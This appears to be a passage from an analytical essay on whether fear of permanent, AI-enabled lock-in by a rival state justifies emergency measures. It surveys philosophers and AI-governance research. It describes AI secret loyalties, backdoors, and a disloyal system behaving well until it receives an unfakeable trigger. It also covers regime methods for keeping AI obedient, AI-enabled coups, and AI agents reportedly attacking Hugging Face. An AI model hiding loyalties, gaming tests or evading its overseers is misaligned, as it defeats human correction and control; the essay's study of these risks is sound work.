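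Coady, writing in 2004, begins by asking who may claim an emergency. Walzer gives this right to states because they protect political communities. Coady replies that some rebel movements also act for political communities, and asks why the right should not then extend to huge corporations on which many people depend, or to individuals in desperate trouble. He thinks the doctrine is persuasive only because it has "rarity value". People can accept that doing something terrible might be right once in a century, but each new group or danger that qualifies makes the idea less plausible, which Coady compares to devaluing a currency.

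Primoratz accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion. People can misunderstand or misapply any moral rule, so the fact that governments would abuse an exemption does not show there should be none. He would make it much narrower instead. He finds four dangers in Walzer's writing: the destruction of morality itself, an age of barbarism across many countries, the extermination or enslavement of one people, and the loss of a community's "survival and freedom". He dismisses the first as unintelligible. The last can mean merely that a state loses its independence, which he thinks is nowhere near enough to justify killing civilians.

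The AI argument is hard to place on this list. If China could dictate terms to the United States indefinitely, Americans would certainly lose their independence. "Enslavement" might also describe their situation, but Primoratz notes that people have used the word for everything from ancient slavery to life in communist Eastern Europe, so a writer who applied it to Chinese dominance would have to say which sense they meant. The fear that the CCP would replace liberal values with its own is closer to the vague standard that Nathanson criticises.

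Nathanson and Coady discuss the deliberate killing of civilians. Most emergency measures in AI policy are much milder, so individual mistakes are less serious. But governments may claim an emergency more readily when the measure is milder, since a minister who would never bomb a city might well agree to skip some safety tests.

### Does "permanent" narrow the claim?

Lund defends Walzer against the charge that his doctrine contradicts his other views. He thinks the doctrine fits Walzer's emphasis on the value of political community and his doubts about whether abstract philosophy can settle urgent political questions. He also thinks it applies only in a just war, when defeat is imminent and would be morally disastrous, and when there is no other way to avoid that defeat.

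If permanence were an additional requirement, these limits would be even tighter, because a government would have to show that the danger was irreversible as well as close and horrifying. The American government could not have shown this after September 11, because al-Qaeda had no means of ruling the United States for a year, let alone forever. If "permanent" meant lock-in of the whole world, Kirkpatrick's case would fail too, since a communist Nicaragua would not have stopped other countries from resisting communism.

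Aschenbrenner and Amodei use permanence differently. They do not predict that the CCP would exterminate Americans, so they rely on permanence to make up for the harm being less certain to be horrific. Thirty years of foreign domination would be bad, but Walzer's doctrine would probably not cover it, and they suggest that permanent domination is different. Using permanence this way widens the exemption. It also removes some of Lund's limits, because the two countries need not be at war and neither need be facing defeat in the ordinary sense.

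Permanence is also much harder to check. By 1942 British leaders could see how the Nazis treated the countries they had occupied. Nobody can see that a regime will last for a thousand years, but a frightened government will easily believe it. So permanence narrows the claim only if its defenders say exactly what would become irreversible, for whom and by what means, and still require the danger to be horrifying.

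### What would show the sceptics wrong

None of these critics proposes a test for AI, but their arguments suggest some. The historical argument would look much weaker if a dictatorship replaced most of its soldiers and police with AI and then survived a crisis that would have toppled an earlier dictatorship, such as a succession struggle or an uprising that the remaining human officers refused to suppress. That would be evidence about only one country. Evidence for global lock-in would also require a state to keep a decisive advantage over rivals who were trying hard to catch up, for much longer than the four years of the American nuclear monopoly.

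This evidence might arrive too late to be useful, so a fair-minded sceptic should accept weaker evidence, such as security forces in which AI does most of the work and keeps obeying the same instructions through changes of leader and software. If such systems often failed or changed sides, the sceptics' case would be stronger.

To answer the objection about values, defenders of the emergency claim would have to write down their standard before a crisis and show that it excludes September 11 and the Cold War cases in which people wrongly expected communism to last. The standard should also yield the same result when a rival applies it to the defenders' own country. Nathanson and Coady would still reject killing civilians under such a standard, but they would have less reason to object if it permitted only milder measures.

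## The case that lock-in by any winner is the danger

Some writers take the permanence claim seriously but do not share Aschenbrenner's conclusion. They think lock-in is bad because it removes the means of correcting mistakes, and every winner would have mistakes to correct. On this view, people should fear a permanent victory by their own country as well as one by a rival.

### The argument from moral error

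The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that almost every past generation held some values that people now find abominable. Our generation is very unlikely to be the first to have got everything right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies this to AI. If people had trained advanced AI in the 1960s, its moral defects would have been even worse than those of today's systems, and many people at the time would have seen no problem. People in the future may likewise object to things we do without question.

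We cannot learn from this argument which of our values are wrong. It also assumes that values can be mistaken, not just that they change. Someone who doubts this might say that the people of 1900 would think as badly of us as we do of them. But that doubt is not a reason to make today's values permanent, unless we just want our own side to win.

### If 1900 had lasted forever

Suppose a well-meaning democracy such as New Zealand had been able to fix its values forever in 1900. In 1893 it had become the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections, and in 1898 it had introduced a pension for poor people over 65. Its leaders had good reason to think they were ahead of the rest of the world. But women could not stand for parliament, and a man could go to prison for life for having sex with another man. The pension excluded Chinese residents, and Chinese immigrants had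 to pay £100 to enter the country.

New Zealanders later changed all of this. Women gained the right to stand for parliament in 1919. Parliament opened the pension to Chinese residents in 1936, abolished the entry tax in 1944 and legalised sex between men in 1986.

These changes might never have happened under the kind of constitution MacAskill describes in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He imagines a dominant power that builds an AGI to enforce its constitution and makes all military and police AI obey it. The power could consult the original AGI to make sure that later systems had not drifted from their original goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. If New Zealand's politicians of 1900 had been able to enforce their laws this way, they would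 have protected women's right to vote, but they would also have excluded Chinese people from the pension in every later generation.

An unbreakable constitution could have stopped Germany from going from a democracy in 1932 to a dictatorship a year later. MacAskill recognises that leaving one's values open to change can seem reckless, since fascists might take over at some point. But fascists could use the same argument to lock in their own values, since liberals might take over from them.

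Locking in only procedures, such as elections and free speech, would be much better than locking in a whole moral code, but procedures can contain moral errors too. If the democracies of 1900 had made their election rules permanent, women could never have voted in most of them. New Zealand, which already let women vote, would still have kept them out of parliament.

### What used to correct mistakes

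Past mistakes were often corrected because the people who made them died. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views, and suggests that moral progress may work similarly. Advanced technology might let people live indefinitely, so the first generation to have it could stay in power. He also expects most new minds to be AI systems whose goals people will choose. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's values too.

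Lock-in doesn't require a dictator. A free society could design its successors to share its values, believing that it was protecting them from error. MacAskill also thinks people may become able to change their own beliefs directly. A religious believer might choose never to doubt again, and a party member might make himself permanently loyal to prove his commitment. Social pressure could lead much more moderate people to lock in whatever beliefs their community considered beyond question.

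Other sources of change weaken as one group gains power. Open debate forces people to defend their moral views, but a world dictator could avoid hearing any objections. Foreign competition pressures governments to change, but a country that dominated the world would no longer face it. This would be true of American hegemony as well as Chinese hegemony.

A government could also reach lock-in without planning to. MacAskill describes leaders who can make themselves very likely to keep power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Each extension might look sensible, particularly if new weapons made the period dangerous and mass surveillance helped prevent attacks. If he is right, the last good chance to prevent lock-in could come well before anyone had the technology to rule forever.

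MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events he describes will occur. Whether lock-in is an emergency depends heavily on this estimate, though the argument from moral error does not.

### Concentrated power and fixed values

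In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the same technologies could both concentrate power and lock in the values of the people who hold it. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human institutions would not speed up to match, so governments would have to make hard-to-reverse decisions with much less time for trial and error.

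Their clearest example is an obedient robot army like the one Aschenbrenner describes. It makes power easier to seize, and it leaves a leader with fewer people to please afterwards, so he is under less pressure to change his policies. Surveillance could have similar effects.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give what they call a toy example of how a small lead could grow. Suppose the size of an economy at time *t* is e^(t²), so that growth keeps accelerating. A second economy follows the same path one unit of time ahead, so its size is e^((t+1)²). The leader is then e^(2t+1) times as large as the follower, or about 20 times at *t* = 1 and 150 times at *t* = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. The example leaves out the possibility that the follower could steal or copy the leader's technology. But it applies to companies as well as countries, so a company with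 an early lead might outgrow its own country's government.

Some of these technologies could also help prevent a takeover. Surveillance might expose people planning a coup, and AI that verifiably enforced treaties could let two countries trust each other. But the treaties could create their own kind of lock-in, because the countries might be unable to leave even if both came to regret signing.

### How citizens could lose control of a winning state

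The people who control the AI in a winning state might not answer to its voters. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues point out that a state that won the race might not stay stable, especially if it was a democracy. Whoever controlled its superintelligence could carry out what they call a "snap coup", overriding the existing political and military authorities. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three main ways this danger could arise.

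One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Aschenbrenner worries about a dictator who replaces his soldiers with obedient machines, but an elected president could do this too. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and enough legislators got inside to vote to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. Robots that obeyed only the president would have followed an order to use force. Replacing officials with AI would remove a similar check, because officials can refuse to carry out illegal orders or tell a journalist about them.

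In the second case, the AI systems appear to serve the public but secretly serve someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compare such systems to human spies. The AI systems are more dangerous because a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised ones. A government official or a foreign state might be responsible, but Davidson and colleagues think the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI projects, especially leaders who have already replaced their employees with AI loyal to them. Amadori and colleagues add that an engineer or a cyberattack could put a backdoor into a system. If a foreign rival managed this, a country might believe it had won the race while the rival controlled that country's most powerful weapons.

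The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few company executives or government officials might have AI far better than anything available to courts, legislators, journalists or the opposition. In the extreme, one person could have millions of superintelligent systems helping them take power. Even without robots, the AI could plan political strategy, produce propaganda and look for weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, so a leader might never obviously break the law and still become impossible to remove.

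A bigger lead over other countries may make all of this worse. If a government's AI could disarm a nuclear power, it could presumably overcome its own country's police and parliament. Some emergency measures would also increase the danger. Secrecy means fewer people have access to the best systems or can check them for hidden loyalties, and a crash programme may put everything under one chain of command.

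Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a successful American project to build superintelligence would itself be an existential threat to liberal democracy. They doubt that superintelligence can be made accountable to democratic institutions. Even if it can, they expect that a project run as a race would not be accountable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar but milder argument. It calls Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, but warns that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home.

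These arguments show how a coup could happen, but not that one is likely. Most also assume that someone can make very capable AI reliably obedient, which is as uncertain in Washington as in Beijing. As precautions, a government could require military AI to refuse illegal orders and let several independent bodies inspect it. But an army that can never break the constitution is a kind of value lock-in. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether citizens can still amend the constitution, and on who counts as a citizen.

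### If lock-in itself is the emergency

On this view, the emergency, if there is one, is lock-in, and a race between states is only one of its causes. The argument for treating a rival's lead as an emergency assumes that the rival's values are very bad and that emergency measures would not cause something as bad. The first assumption matters less here, because any winner's values would probably include serious mistakes. The second matters much more, because a government that used secrecy and a crash programme to prevent a rival's permanent rule might establish its own.

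Keeping every country from winning would not be enough to prevent lock-in either. MacAskill thinks a balance of power could be permanent if defence became much easier than attack, because several powers could then keep their territory forever, each with its own fixed values. Countries could also lock in a treaty peacefully, and individuals could fix their own beliefs without any government asking them to.

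Writers who share this worry disagree about what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to keep access to the best AI spread among many parties, within and between countries. They also want power-sharing agreements made before AI starts to accelerate research rapidly, because such agreements may not be feasible later. Agreeing early makes sense because a country that does not know whether it will win has more reason to accept limits on the winner.

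Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to stop the development of AGI altogether, at least until humanity as a whole can make the decision deliberately. He thinks every company and country in the race is mistaken to believe it would be the best steward of the power it is seeking, because AGI would take that power for itself instead of giving it to them. If he is right, the winner's values would hardly matter.

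*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that overreacting to other dangers could lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime, locked in by the power of AI. For example, a government that feared that terrorists would use AI might restrict the technology to a few trusted people and watch everyone else closely. Declaring an emergency to prevent lock-in could have the same result if it gave one agency the power to decide who could build AI.

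This view is a much stronger argument for limiting what governments and companies can do than for breaking ordinary rules. Most of the measures it supports, such as independent inspection and wider access, can be justified without an emergency. If the view justified sabotaging a rival's programme, it could also justify sabotaging one's own government's programme, which few people who call a Chinese lead an emergency would accept.

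### Are some winners much worse?

The best objection to this view is that it treats very different outcomes as the same. A permanent New Zealand of 1900 would have been unjust, but far better than a permanent Third Reich. The argument from moral error shows that every winner would get something wrong, but not that every winner's mistakes would be equally serious, or that all of them would be serious enough for a supreme emergency.

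MacAskill thinks some winners would be worse than others. He thinks it would be strange to judge whether an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one but refuse to judge whether American or Chinese hegemony would be better. He also thinks a world dictatorship would probably be particularly bad. People who seek that much power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic. A dictator would also not need to compromise with people who had different moral views, whereas a society with many centres of power can often give each group some of what it cares about most.

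MacAskill and Moorhouse also distinguish between democracies and authoritarian states. They worry that authoritarian states might grow faster in an industrial boom, because they can save more and ignore environmental rules, and that this could shift power decisively away from democracies. They would like datacentres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries in particular.

Amodei's answer is that democracies should win and then keep their advantage. In a passage of *Machines of Loving Grace* that Amadori and colleagues quote, he hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies have the upper hand. He wants that advantage to last, not the laws of 1991, when no country allowed same-sex couples to marry. If the democracies kept free elections and open debate, they could go on correcting mistakes of this kind, so most of their values would not be permanent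 even though their dominance would be.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it makes no difference who wins. It is less effective against *AI-Enabled Coups*, because it assumes that the winning democracy would still be a democracy afterwards. MacAskill's point about the personalities of dictators would also apply to someone who seized power in Washington. So it matters how well democratic institutions are holding up now, and how racing affects both sides' caution.

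Both concerns can be right. Suppose, for illustration, that each side is equally likely to win, and that the chance of permanent dictatorship is 80 per cent if the rival wins and 20 per cent if one's own side wins. The overall risk is 50 per cent. A crash programme that raised one's own side's chance of winning to 60 per cent would cut the overall risk to 44 per cent. But if the programme's secrecy and haste also raised the risk of dictatorship after one's own side won from 20 to 30 per cent, the overall risk would return to 50 per cent. Someone could therefore think a rival's victory would be far worse and still have no reason to support the programme.

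## Whether AI could make a regime permanent

To last indefinitely, a regime would have to keep its AI loyal and its enemies weak. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the fullest account of how it might do both. The argument depends on AGI but not on superintelligence. It also doesn't assume that lock-in would be possible as soon as AGI existed, since making AI stable enough might take much longer.

### Storing a regime's values

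Rulers have always had trouble controlling how later generations interpret them. The people who wrote the Bible still influence its readers, but nobody can ask them about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that future rulers could leave behind minds as well as texts. A computer might simulate a ruler's brain in detail, and later officials could ask this emulation what to do. If that proved impossible, an AI system could question the regime's founders about thousands of difficult cases and use their answers to predict what they would have thought about new ones.

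Computers sometimes make errors when they store or copy data, but engineers know how to correct them. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If each of three copies independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are, which happens 2.8 per cent of the time. With five copies, the figure falls below 1 per cent. More efficient codes are just as reliable but need much less storage, and similar methods can correct errors in long calculations.

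An earthquake could destroy every copy in a building, so the regime would also have to spread copies around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Ord has estimated the risk of a natural disaster that ends civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. The worst asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions do much of their damage by blocking sunlight, which kills plants, and nuclear-powered machines could survive that.

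Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this part of their argument solid, which seems right. But even a perfect record of a dictator's wishes would keep his regime in power only if people or AI systems continued to obey it.

### Getting AI to obey

*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people, but argues that a regime seeking lock-in would face a fairly easy version of the problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, so the regime would not have to control anything much smarter than its own officials. The AI could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant regime could ban anything better. Its values would not have to match the ruler's exactly, since he might prefer an AI that mostly agreed with him to a series of successors who might not agree with him at all.

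A regime can accept slow and expensive AI only after it has won the race. While the race is close, a government that tested its AI thoroughly would risk falling behind. If it won by skipping some tests, it would start its rule with an AI army it had not fully checked. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that people who deploy AI widely before they can align it may never get another chance.

Today's AI agents are not perfectly loyal, as OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about the AI a government could build with fifty years and no competitors. It is better evidence about the AI a government might have at the end of a hurried race, which is the situation Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear.

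### Resets, supervisors and votes

An AI that was loyal to a regime at first might not stay loyal. It would have to keep learning about the world, and if its values were intertwined with its beliefs, as they seem to be in humans, learning could change its values. Error correction would not prevent this, because it ensures only that a computer runs its program correctly. A robot policeman whose program ran perfectly might still hear an argument that persuaded it to stop arresting people.

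*AGI and Lock-in* describes several precautions. The regime could regularly reset its AI systems to a state it had already tested, so that a robot policeman started each day with the same memories and opinions. AIs working as researchers and engineers would need longer memories, but copies that had learned less could supervise them and approve each new design. For important decisions, the regime could start several fresh copies of the original AI, present the evidence to each in a different order, and treat it as a warning if their answers depended on the order.

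The regime could also test its AI in simulated crises, which works best if the AI cannot tell them from real ones. But a disloyal system might behave loyally until it received a signal that the testers could not fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. The regime would then need to examine the system's internal workings to discover its intentions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a regime willing to devote the resources could eventually develop AI it understood well enough to do this.

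Finally, many AI systems could vote on what to do. The earlier arithmetic would apply only if they made mistakes independently. Three copies of the same AI are much more alike than three human judges, and an argument that persuaded one copy to disobey might persuade all of them. If one case in a hundred triggered a flaw that every copy shared, the majority would be wrong at least 1 per cent of the time, even with a million copies. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends voting only as a protection against drift that is effectively random. Many agents took part together in the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that other kinds of failure are possible.

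A secret loyalty of the kind *AI-Enabled Coups* describes would be even harder to remove. If every system derived from the same compromised original, all the copies would vote the same way, the supervisors would approve, and each reset would restore the loyalty.

A very cautious regime could try to keep dangerous ideas away from its AI. It could train simple AI systems to recognise arguments that had caused trouble before, ban philosophy, or stop technological progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that even an incoherent set of values might last if nobody could examine it. This is perhaps the most convincing route to very long stability, and also one of the grimmest. But a country that stopped inventing things while its rivals continued would soon become weaker than them, so it would have to defeat them first.

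### Holding down everyone else

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a regime could suppress its enemies, assuming it already has uncontested military and economic dominance and as many loyal AI systems as it needs. In the extreme case, it could assign each person an AI to watch them at all times.

In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together probably did at least as much computation as a human brain. Using eight such chips per person to watch eight billion people constantly would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world produced in 2022. But the price of computation has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years at the fastest rate, the surveillance would cost about $2.3 trillion a year, which a world government could afford, but at the slowest rate it would still cost more than the world's 2022 output.

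The regime probably would not need to watch people so closely. If its police and army were truly loyal, everyone else's opinions might not matter, as long as nobody could build weapons or a rival power that threatened it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do more damage in a world with one central authority than in a divided one.

### What the argument does and does not claim

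*AGI and Lock-in* argues that such institutions are feasible, not that they are likely, and says that almost nobody may want one whose goals they could never change. The argument also requires either that one institution already has uncontested dominance, or that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create one and give it the means to defend itself. A state does not meet this demanding condition merely by having the best AI models.

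Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether. They are less confident about trillions of years, which would require space travel and might involve meeting aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, and they say people should give it at least a 20 per cent chance of being feasible. The least certain steps are getting AI to adopt the right goals and keeping those goals from drifting. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but say they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

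A regime that lasted a few thousand years would be enough to support the emergency argument, so the possibility of alien interference hardly matters. Drift in the AI's values is a more serious concern, because a regime's AI could turn against it within the first decade.

### What ended past regimes

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have ended or transformed past regimes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological and social change, and rebellion. AI would affect each of these very differently.

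AI could do most to prevent rebellions that depend on soldiers or police changing sides, because loyal machines would do their work instead. A rebellion could also succeed by overpowering the regime's supporters, but that would be much harder if the regime had a robot army and the rebels did not.

The effect of ending ageing is less clear. If Caplan is right about succession in the Soviet Union and China, an immortal ruler, or an AI that carried on his policies, would make a large difference. But *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be true, because most dictators may lose power before old age can remove them, while the few who rule until they die, such as Stalin and Mao, leave behind successors with different ideas. Ending ageing would then do little for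 a typical dictator but might matter a great deal for the most secure ones, who are also the most likely to achieve lock-in.

New technology can change people's values even when nobody attacks the government. The printing press, for example, helped spread Protestantism. AI would probably speed up this kind of change for a while, because it would help people invent things faster. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect the effect to end once people have invented all the major technologies, or earlier if one group is so dominant that no invention could help its opponents overtake it.

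That leaves foreign intervention, which AI would not remove for an ordinary country. Japan had almost completely given up guns during its long isolation, but its government started buying them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A regime could be safe from its own people and still be forced to change by foreign threats. Only a regime that dominated the world, or had an unbreakable defence, could ignore those threats.

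### How low the yearly risk would have to be

If a regime has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving for *n* years is 0.98^*n*, which falls to one half after 34 years. Such a regime would have about a one in five chance of lasting as long as the Kim family, which has ruled North Korea since 1948. There have been many dictatorships, so it is not surprising that some have lasted several generations, and their survival does not show that they are close to permanent.

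To have even odds of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07 per cent. If the risk starts at 2 per cent, AI would have to remove more than 96 per cent of it. Removing 90 per cent would give the regime even odds of lasting about 350 years, which would be terrible for the people living under it but not permanent. This is a good reason to doubt arguments that list the main causes of collapse and explain how AI could deal with each, because the causes nobody thought of might be enough to bring the regime down within a few centuries.

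But the calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. If a regime's yearly risk of collapse were 2 per cent for its first 20 years, 1 per cent for the next 20, and kept halving every 20 years, it would have about a 45 per cent chance of never collapsing. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" could work this way, with each period of survival giving the regime more time to make itself safer. A dictator could start with imperfect technology, as long as it improved faster than threats to his rule accumulated.

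We also do not know how likely the regime would be to fall in any given year. If there is a 90 per cent chance that AI would leave that yearly risk at 2 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it would remove nearly all of it, the regime has about a 10 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that AI removes the risk, so evidence about ordinary dictatorships would not change the estimate much.

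### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence that AI already helps a dictatorship comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines facial recognition in China using data on political unrest and local government purchases. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

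Local police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after an episode of unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which suggests that they meant to use the software rather than just impress their superiors. But it is hard to tell whether the software worked, because places that expect trouble buy more of it, and a simple comparison might therefore make AI appear to cause unrest.

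Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether police AI reduces unrest, because some weather makes unrest more likely and the police cannot control it. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more police AI than in places that had bought less. They also checked AI that local governments had bought for other purposes and found no such effect. This makes it less likely that places with more police AI had less unrest simply because they were richer or better run.

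They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49 per cent more software products, including some for ordinary customers. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its population may therefore get better AI, which it can use to increase its control.

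This is strong evidence that AI can reduce protest, but protest is only one of the things that end regimes. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and began to reform it, and street cameras would not have stopped his reforms. The study also covers only a few years, during which the AI still depended on human police. Agencies that bought more of it hired fewer new officers and shifted towards more highly skilled desk jobs, but their officers could in principle still refuse orders. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability is mainly due to AI.

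### Hanson and Karnofsky on competition

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) describes lock-in as one of the weaker parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He thinks, as *AGI and Lock-in* argues, that technology could remove many of the usual sources of change. He often imagines a society of digital people, minds like ours that run on computers. They would not have to age, and whoever controlled the computers could see everything they did and reset their world if anything important changed.

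Karnofsky is less sure about competition between societies. A government with total control at home could still face an attack from abroad, and technological progress would help the attackers too. He attributes this objection to *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. As Karnofsky describes Hanson's view, competition and population growth would eventually fill the world with beings who had to work almost constantly to survive. No dictator could choose a set of values and keep them forever, because groups with more productive values would take over.

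If Hanson is right, a victorious CCP could not make its doctrine permanent unless that doctrine was also the best at winning wars and increasing production. But Karnofsky points out that the result might still be predictable, with the most ambitious and aggressive groups controlling most of the galaxy. Under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, that could count as lock-in even though nobody had chosen it.

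Karnofsky suggests three ways competition might end. The first society to automate science might move the equivalent of several centuries ahead of everyone else within months. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and agree not to attack each other. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Only the first would make a rival's lead decisive. In the other two cases, several powers, possibly including the United States, could each lock in their own values.

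Karnofsky also expects lock-in eventually because a society that is open to change can lock itself in at any time, and could not easily go back. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of lock-in each year would add up to about 63 per cent over 1,000 years. But we cannot infer from this who would lock society in, or that an AI race would be the cause. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his reasoning about lock-in.

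### Could a lead become dominance?

Aschenbrenner expects an AI lead to produce military dominance. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a country could instead become dominant through trade and investment. A country with AGI could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so its growth might keep accelerating, as it does in MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example.

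Forethought uses a simple formula to show how a fairly small economic lead could become enormous if AGI greatly accelerated growth. An economy that starts at size *Y*₀ has size *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) after time *t*, where *k* is a constant. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another. By the time the larger one has doubled, it is three times as large as the smaller one, and by the time it has grown fivefold, it is six times as large. The formula cannot hold for long, because it implies infinite output after a finite time, and Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

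Trade between other countries makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries that produce the rest traded with each other and had the same technology as the United States, they would grow faster than it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks AI might raise the United States' share above half, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. It thinks China might also pass half if it led on AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. If they kept trading with each other and could match China's technology, China could not outgrow them all.

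They could probably obtain at least some of that technology. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover. Forethought says that even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computation, made it much easier for others to build something similar. Companies can train models on the outputs of a rival's model, and they can buy robots and take them apart. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad. If American AI told German workers how to make better robots in German factories, many of the new robots would be in Germany.

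Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. In the most likely version, an American-led alliance extends its existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group takes over a country and uses obedient AI to block trade. This complicates the emergency argument, because the country worried about a rival's lead belongs to the bloc with the best chance of outgrowing everyone else.

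A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks this underestimates the leader. If AI replaced a company's human researchers, none would be left to leak its secrets, and a foreign government could not plant a spy among them. Even a small country with a big enough head start might then outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. This is a serious objection to assuming that countries will copy technology as they have in the past, but secrecy about research would not stop people from studying the products that the country sold. Other countries might also have years to catch up if the rapid improvement in AI software ended before the leader had built its new factories.

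The present gap appears small from the Korea Times' account, and even Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 gives the United States a lead of only a year or two. Whether a lead of that size would become dominance depends on the speed of progress. If AI compressed a century of research into a few years, a one-year lead might be worth decades of ordinary progress. But if progress continued at roughly its present speed, the follower would have the same technology a year later, and the leader would have had little time to build an army with it.

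### How likely is it?

Writing for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Stephen Clare estimated the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%" in *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). An earlier version of his longer article, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. The current version puts it at about 0.3 per cent, roughly 90 times as high. That figure is the product of a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible in roughly the next century, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries to achieve it, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed.

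A revision that large shows how little anyone knows about these numbers, and Clare says he is very uncertain about all of them. Some critics think the 25 per cent chance that anyone would try is too low and others think it is too high, but many rulers have wanted to stay in power for as long as possible.

The 5 per cent figure is low partly because Clare expects the rest of the world to resist, so governments cannot cite it as a reason to do nothing. It is also an average over many possible futures. A rival's chance of success would be much higher than 5 per cent if it already had a decisive advantage and wanted to rule forever, and much lower if other countries could copy its technology within a year.

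David Althaus, who has written about the risks from malevolent leaders, replied to the earlier figure of 1 in 30,000. He agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future, but he thinks the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a significant part of it, and cause enormous suffering indefinitely, may be more than 1 per cent. Althaus points out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War, whereas Clare assumes that most countries would have a strong incentive to oppose a totalitarian superpower. Althaus guesses that autocracies now produce 20 to 25 per cent of the world's output, and that a group of them might keep a similar share of the future if none of them reformed.

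These estimates disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different outcomes. Clare's calculation requires a regime to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, while Althaus's estimate only requires it to survive alongside them. 80,000 Hours itself suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the distant future through a government entrenched in one powerful country. That would be a disaster, but it would not require an AI lead.

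Caplan's estimates depend heavily on whether other countries stay independent. He gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country is left. These are only guesses, and he made them in 2008, long before today's AI. But if he is even roughly right, a rival's AI lead makes permanent tyranny much more likely only if it also threatens the independence of other countries.

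## Whether permanence is the kind of harm that justifies breaking the rules

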